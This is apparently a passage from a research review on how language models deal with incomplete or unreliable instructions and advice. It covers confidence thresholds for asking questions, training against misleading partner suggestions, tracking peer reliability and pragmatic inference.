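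A rating from 1 to 4 is also not a probability. The regression estimates put GPT-5.1's average rating for Lisa's incomplete instructions at about 2.8 and Gemini's for Pia's at about 2.9. Despite these similar ratings, in the other experiment GPT-5.1 asked no questions in that situation, while Gemini asked almost every time. A model that distinguishes between speakers must therefore still determine whether its uncertainty is high enough to justify a question.

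*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with factual questions. A right answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. The models answered almost every question regardless of the penalty, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

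All ten models scored better on a very hard exam when the researchers applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the stated confidence was useful, because with high penalties for wrong answers, every model still had a negative average score and would have done better by declining every question. The experiment does show that the models were far too willing to answer.

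Models can also change their decisions while their stated beliefs barely change. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), adding fabricated evidence to unanswerable questions made models commit to an answer 48 percentage points more often, but moved their stated probabilities by only about 3 points.

However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that models do use an internal sense of confidence when deciding whether to answer. It distinguishes between forming that confidence and having a policy for acting on it, and GPT-5.1's results in Build What I Mean look like a failure of policy. But *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that a low rating for one of Lisa's structures may show only that the model was less committed to it, not that it had estimated Lisa's reliability.

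A useful next test would be to tell the models that Pia's omissions are reliable and Lisa's are not. If the models still asked both speakers questions equally often, the problem would be how they decide, not what they have learned. In that case, a simple program could keep a record for each speaker and apply the 0.75 threshold on the models' behalf.

### How far the results extend

The benchmark applies the same penalty to every question, whereas real interruptions vary in how disruptive they are. This is a minor limitation for judging the models. If the penalty is c points, the break-even probability is 1 − c/20, so asking only Lisa is the best policy for any penalty between 0 and about 13 points. Varying the penalty would still be worthwhile, because it would show whether a model that asks everyone at 5 points starts to distinguish between speakers at 10.

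The materials are narrow. Each task has only a few building steps, and the only missing details are colors and numbers. Neither speaker lies, changes over time or gives a wrong answer to a question. One probability would not be enough to describe a colleague who is careless about file names but careful about dates.

The models also date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Bila and colleagues chose these three partly because they had responded to ambiguity in a pilot test, and left out two others whose confidence was always near the maximum. The results may therefore make models of that time look better than they were. Newer models may well do better, but being good at tasks is not enough to make a model recognize when it should stop. In the AgentAbstain tests, Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, a later model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 91.7% of the time when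 it should have acted but only 43.6% when it should have stopped.

### Listeners trained for different kinds of speaker

Training can prepare a listener for a certain kind of speaker. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) trained small neural networks as listeners that had to pick out an image of a colored shape from a one- or two-word message. An explicit speaker chose words for a literal listener, while a concise speaker expected the listener to reason about what else it could have said and so used slightly fewer words. When there were four other images, the concise speaker averaged 1.09 words per message, compared with 1.24 for the explicit speaker.

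The literal listener learned how well each message matched each image and chose the best match. The pragmatic listener reasoned about the speaker during training as well, so it learned the meanings of words while allowing for what the speaker might have left out. The table shows their accuracy in a final test with the explicit speaker.

| Listener | Trained with the explicit speaker | Trained with the concise speaker |
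|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| Pragmatic | 84.8% | 83.2% |

Naszádi and colleagues found that both listeners learned more from the explicit speaker, whose longer messages gave them more information about each image. They had expected listeners to do best with speakers at a matching level. Reasoning about the speaker during training raised accuracy by 4.1 points with either speaker, which was more than the accuracy lost by learning from the concise one.

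Adding the reasoning only after training helped much less. For a listener that had learned word meanings literally, it raised accuracy with the concise speaker from 80.5% to 81.2% and made almost no difference with the explicit one. This suggests that prompting an already trained model to consider the speaker's intentions may achieve less than training it to do so, although a game with eleven words is very different from ordinary instructions.

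Each of these listeners also used a fixed assumption about how its speaker chose words, and none had to infer which kind of speaker it was dealing with. Both speakers were always truthful and knew which image they meant.

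## Training a listener to discount unhelpful messages

A listener can learn to resist bad advice if it trains with a partner whose suggestions are sometimes wrong. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) proposes a method for this called the Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR). ICR is meant to produce a model that accepts useful suggestions and rejects the others without being told which are useful.

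They illustrate the problem with a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason described in 1968. Every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Players see U, S, 8 and 9, and must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number behind it. The right answer is U and 9, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The model plans to turn over only U, and its partner suggests also checking the 8 for a vowel. This sounds sensible but is useless, since the rule allows any letter behind an even number. An easily led model turns over U and 8, while a better listener rejects the 8 and chooses U and 9.

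### The penalty for being influenced

During training, the model reads the conversation and the partner's latest suggestion, then writes a response. The method records the probability the model assigned to each token of that response. It then gives the model the same input with an added warning that the suggestion "will definitely not improve your performance", and records the probabilities of the same tokens. If the warning makes the response much less probable, the model was relying on the suggestion being helpful, and training penalizes the difference.

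The objective has three terms:

expected task reward − λ₁ × KL(model ‖ reference model) − λ₂ × KL(model ‖ model with warning)

The task reward encourages correct solutions. In a version of the puzzle where players only state positions, the model gets 1 point for each card it judges correctly, −1 for each it judges wrongly and 0.5 for saying it is unsure. The next term keeps the model close to a reference model that imitates good players, and the last term is the new penalty. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties.

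Suppose the model accepts the useless 8 with probability 0.5 without the warning and 0.1 with it. The difference is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51, so the penalty is about 0.10 when λ₂ is 0.2. The penalty is zero for a model that accepts the 8 with probability 0.1 in both cases.

However, a model that accepts the 8 with probability 0.9 either way also incurs no penalty. It can do this because the warning doesn't hide the suggestion, so only the task reward teaches it to reject the 8. The penalty also applies to good suggestions. If the partner proposes the 9, and the model accepts it with probability 0.9 normally but 0.5 with the warning, the difference is 0.37 and the penalty is 0.07. That is small compared with the 2 points between a right judgment and a wrong one, but a larger λ₂ would penalize the model more for following good advice.

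Nath and Krishnaswamy also offer a theorem that standard training generally falls short in this setting because it treats suggestions as ordinary context rather than as another agent's actions. This is less convincing when the partner never changes, because its suggestions are then a predictable part of the environment. A method that maximized reward over whole conversations with that partner would learn how much to trust its suggestions. Standard methods may still fall short in practice because they often train on single recorded turns, but ICR also trains this way.

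A second theorem shows that the model's performance approaches the best possible as λ₂ grows, apart from errors in learning the task itself. The proof assumes that an ideal player would respond almost identically with and without the warning. This is true only if the partner's suggestions hardly matter, so the guarantee doesn't cover a partner with a lot to teach.

### Results with a fixed partner

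GPT-4o produced the training data by playing both roles in 15-turn conversations. Nath and Krishnaswamy trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to imitate the players and then applied ICR. They tested it on the card puzzle and on the Weights Task, in which players use a balance scale to work out the weights of colored blocks. Each test was 100 conversations with the same GPT-4o partner. The Weights Task score is how many of 37 possible facts the players agreed on, adjusted for correctness. The card score is accuracy from 0 to 1.

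| Training method | Weights Task | Card selection |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4o | 5.97 | 0.71 |
| PPO | 7.37 | 0.81 |
| IPO | 7.64 | 0.78 |
| DPO | 9.56 | 0.82 |
| ICR | 14.06 | 0.88 |

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, is the most informative comparison because ICR is PPO with the extra penalty. The penalty nearly doubled the Weights Task score. ICR also scored higher than PPO when the players could only state positions, by 10.87 to 7.81 on the Weights Task and 0.85 to 0.79 on the cards.

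Warnings were much less effective without the penalty. In a smaller test of 50 conversations per task, PPO with a warning in half of its training prompts scored 8.34 and 0.79. A model prompted to resist every suggestion, but not trained with ICR, scored 6.89 and 0.74.

The model earned more reward on the card puzzle with a moderate penalty (λ₂ = 0.2) than with λ₂ at 0.01 or 1.0. Nath and Krishnaswamy say that the low value left the model poor at telling helpful suggestions from misleading ones, and that the high value made it prioritize consistency over the task. But the comparison measured only reward during training, so it doesn't directly show which kinds of suggestions each model accepted.

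### Whether it also ignores good advice

A model could avoid the penalty by ignoring its partner. To check for this, Nath and Krishnaswamy hid the partner's suggestions from the trained model in 50 conversations per task. Its scores fell to 7.23 on the Weights Task and 0.75 on the cards, so it had clearly been using the suggestions. With an untrained Llama 3 8B as the partner, it scored 8.45 and 0.80.

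This is good evidence that training didn't simply teach the model to ignore suggestions, but much weaker evidence that the model can tell good suggestions from bad ones. A model that followed every suggestion to the same degree could also do best with a strong partner, and slightly better with a weak partner than with none.

The GPT-4o partner was also designed to be helpful. Its prompt for the card puzzle included a warning that players often forget to check odd numbers, and instructions to give hints that lead them to notice such gaps without revealing the answer. Some of its suggestions were still poor, but no test used a deliberately misleading partner. Nath and Krishnaswamy acknowledge that ICR needs testing with more varied partners, including people.

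Individual conversations show that the trained players could still make both kinds of mistake. In one, the partner asked the right question, whether odd numbers could have vowels behind them. One of the five players ended with the right pair, E and 5, but three stuck with E and 4. In another, a player who started with the right pair later agreed to E, T and 2. The partner had only asked for clarification about T, but another player had argued for it. The penalty covers the partner's suggestions, so it doesn't directly protect against persuasion by a fellow player.

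A more direct test would give the model a good suggestion, a bad one or none at the same point in a conversation, then compare what it does in each case. Switching to a more or less reliable partner partway through would show whether the model detects the change.

Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, study the same two tasks from the speaker's side by training the partner. They compared ordinary players with players prompted to modify the partner's suggestions. Modifying suggestions helped or hurt the group depending on how the partner was trained. With a partner trained specifically to encourage reflection, groups that modified suggestions agreed on 8.30 facts in the Weights Task, compared with 5.14 for ordinary groups. With a partner trained only by imitation, they agreed on 4.17, compared with 5.24 for ordinary groups.

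### Judging peers by their track record

ICR does not track a partner's past mistakes. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, give a model a history of its peers' answers to earlier questions, followed by their answers to a new one. As they define it, the history does not mark which answers were correct, so the model has to judge who was right.

The researchers first trained small models with ordinary rewards for correct final answers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. At test time, they reversed the roles, so the peer with the good record gave a wrong answer and the other gave a right one. A model that relied on the peers' records should have done much worse. When the peers explained their reasoning, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics, and it rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on programming questions. The model had learned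 to judge the current answers and made little use of the records.

It still depended heavily on its peers. When both gave wrong answers, its accuracy fell to 48.7% on mathematics and 32.4% on programming.

Zhou and colleagues' solution splits the task into two steps. In the first, the model sees only the history, describes each peer and names the most reliable one, earning a reward if it names the right peer. In the second, it sees its description, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. It earns a separate reward for a correct final answer. The table shows Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy.

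| Training | Mathematics, answers only | Programming, answers only | Mathematics, with reasoning | Programming, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 73.0% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Two steps, no reward for naming the peer | 75.7% | 77.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Two steps, with that reward | 81.1% | 89.2% | 100% | 100% |

Hiding the new question during the first step improves accuracy. When the model saw everything at once and earned both rewards, its accuracy on answer-only mathematics fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. It had learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers instead of the history. One peer was always right, which makes the perfect scores less remarkable, since the model only had to find and follow that peer.

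A harder test used science questions and four peers of different ability. When the peers gave only their answers, Qwen 3 4B scored 70.0% using the two-step method, 42.5% when it saw those answers without the peers' history, and 55.0% when it worked alone. Stronger models gained most when three of the peers gave deliberately flawed answers. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, rose from 90.0% to 100% with these peers. With ordinary peers, it fell from 90.0% to 85.0%, a difference of only two answers on the 40-question test.

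Models using the two-step method relied on the record. When the researchers reversed the peers' roles again, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. This shows that the method works as intended, but also that a formerly reliable peer could mislead the model. Zhou and colleagues warn about this risk and leave changes in reliability to future work.

### Updating the record

Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, address changing reliability by updating a numerical memory of each peer after every question. The memory is a matrix, but apart from a constant factor, the score it gives a peer on a new question is:

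score = Σ γ^age × similarity² × (+1 if the peer was right, −1 if wrong)

The sum is over past questions. Similarity measures how close each past question is to the new one, on a scale from −1 to 1, and γ is a number below 1 that makes older results count less.

This allows the listener to trust a speaker on one subject and not another. Suppose a colleague answers four questions, alternating between dates and file names, and is right about both dates and wrong about both names. The latest result has age 0, and questions on different subjects have similarity 0. If γ is 0.9, the colleague's score is 0.9³ + 0.9 = 1.63 for a question about dates and −0.9² − 1 = −1.81 for one about file names. A single average would give the colleague an accuracy of 50% on both subjects. Unlike the Bayesian update for careful and careless speakers, this rule gives equal weight to a success and a failure that have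 the same age and the same similarity to the current question.

A second matrix records which peers tend to be right or wrong together, to help the system recognize agreement that comes from shared errors. When the central model judges a peer's answer, the stored memory of that peer shifts the model's internal activity.

Feng and colleagues tested five central models with three peers that were good at different kinds of task, then changed which peer was reliable. When most of the history reflected the change, the smallest central model, Qwen3 0.6B, chose a correct answer 71.10% of the time with the memory and 46.22% without it. Without the memory, it picked the same peer on about two thirds of questions, no matter how reliable that peer was. The four larger models gained 3 to 12 points with the memory.

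When the history was evenly split between the old pattern and the new one, the memory lowered the larger models' accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Feng and colleagues argue that the memory accurately reflected an ambiguous history. But a mixed history should make a listener fall back on its own judgment, which had been more accurate. The memory needs a way to represent how uninformative a mixed history is.

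On six other benchmarks, simply weighting the peers' votes by their scores gave about 60.9% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary majority vote. The gain is small, but there was little room for a larger one, since always choosing the best peer for each subject would have scored 60.8%.

The method requires feedback afterward on whether each peer was right, including peers whose answers it didn't use. Accuracy rose as the share of questions with this feedback increased from 5% to 100%. A model that follows instructions usually gets less feedback, because only the instruction it carries out produces results.

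Reliability also means something different for instructions than for answers. The owner of the folder is the authority on whether to delete the old drafts, so a track record can only show how well the owner's words match what they want. If the record is poor, the model might need to ask a question. Neither method trains a model to do this, although the models in Build What I Mean mostly failed to adapt when they asked questions.

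### Recovering what the speaker meant

Discounting a message leaves the listener with less information, so it is sometimes better to work out what the speaker meant. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to do this by considering what else the speaker could have said, much as the RSA model does.

The model creates its own training material by writing short scenarios, each with a question and an answer that depend on an implied meaning. It then judges their quality and discards the worse half, which left 3,000 questions for Qwen3 14B. The model answers these using a prompt that tells it to compare the speaker's words with what the speaker would probably have said to convey a different meaning. The method keeps the responses that the model judges correct and trains the model to produce them without the prompt. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a copy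 of the original model accepts. On 100 examples, this judge agreed with people 80% of the time.

| Qwen3 14B | General pragmatics | Implied yes or no | Indirect references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.66% | 82.67% | 71.77% |
| Same training, without alternatives | 84.62% | 84.33% | 76.15% |
| PragReST | 85.80% | 86.50% | 80.31% |

The average gain was 5.5 percentage points, of which 3.0 came from training that didn't mention alternatives. Considering alternatives therefore added about 2.5 points. This modest gain brought the model to roughly human accuracy on all three tests, though the difference on the general test is well within the margin of error.

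Park and colleagues also classified the models' mistakes on the general test. Cases of missed intent fell from 40 to 22, and overly literal readings from 30 to 15. Inferences unsupported by the context did not decrease.

That last result matters for unhelpful speakers because the training prompt includes an instruction to assume a "roughly rational and informative speaker". Suppose someone says "Delete the March drafts." A listener trained this way may conclude that the April drafts should stay, since the speaker could have said "all the drafts". This inference only makes sense if the speaker knows about the April drafts. PragReST may therefore help with indirect speakers but leave the model too trusting of careless or ignorant ones. A natural next step would be to combine it with an estimate of the speaker's reliability.

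### Grice's maxims as instructions

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, use a prompt instead of training. They tell GPT-4 to check each instruction against Grice's maxims and decide what to do if it breaks one:

| Problem with the instruction | Maxim | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A detail is missing | Quantity | Infer the detail and act |
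| It contains incorrect information | Quality | Ask |
| It has nothing to do with the task | Relation | Ask |
| It has several readings | Manner | Ask |

When the agent asks a question, it also suggests sensible options. For example, if someone requests a green key and there isn't one, the agent offers to fetch the yellow key, the red key or both.

The prompt was tested on 55 instructions in a grid puzzle where a person and an agent collect keys to reach a gem. In one case, the person says "Can you pass me the red keys?" when there are three red keys and two red doors block the way. The agent works out that the person needs two keys when its prompt includes the maxims, but fetches only one when the maxims are left out.

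With the maxims, the agent's task accuracy was 95.27%, compared with 74.73% without them, and its responses were 43% shorter. Saad and colleagues report that the difference in accuracy is statistically significant. However, the first author did all the scoring, and some of the other measures, such as clarity, were subjective. The version with the maxims also had to identify the problem before it responded, as its 14 worked examples did, so some of the benefit may come from this extra step rather than the maxims.

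The agent identified every faulty instruction correctly. Its only mistakes were labeling 3 of the 20 clear instructions as incomplete, which should do little harm if it still infers the right action.

The fixed rules are convenient but ignore how much harm a wrong guess could do. An agent told to unlock one of two identical red doors would ask which one, even if both led to the gem. It would also guess a missing detail even when a wrong guess could be disastrous. These mistakes matter little in a puzzle, but an agent with permission to delete files would need to weigh the possible harm before deciding whether to guess or ask. The prompt also makes the agent treat each instruction separately, so the agent would keep filling in missing details for a speaker who had already misled it several times.
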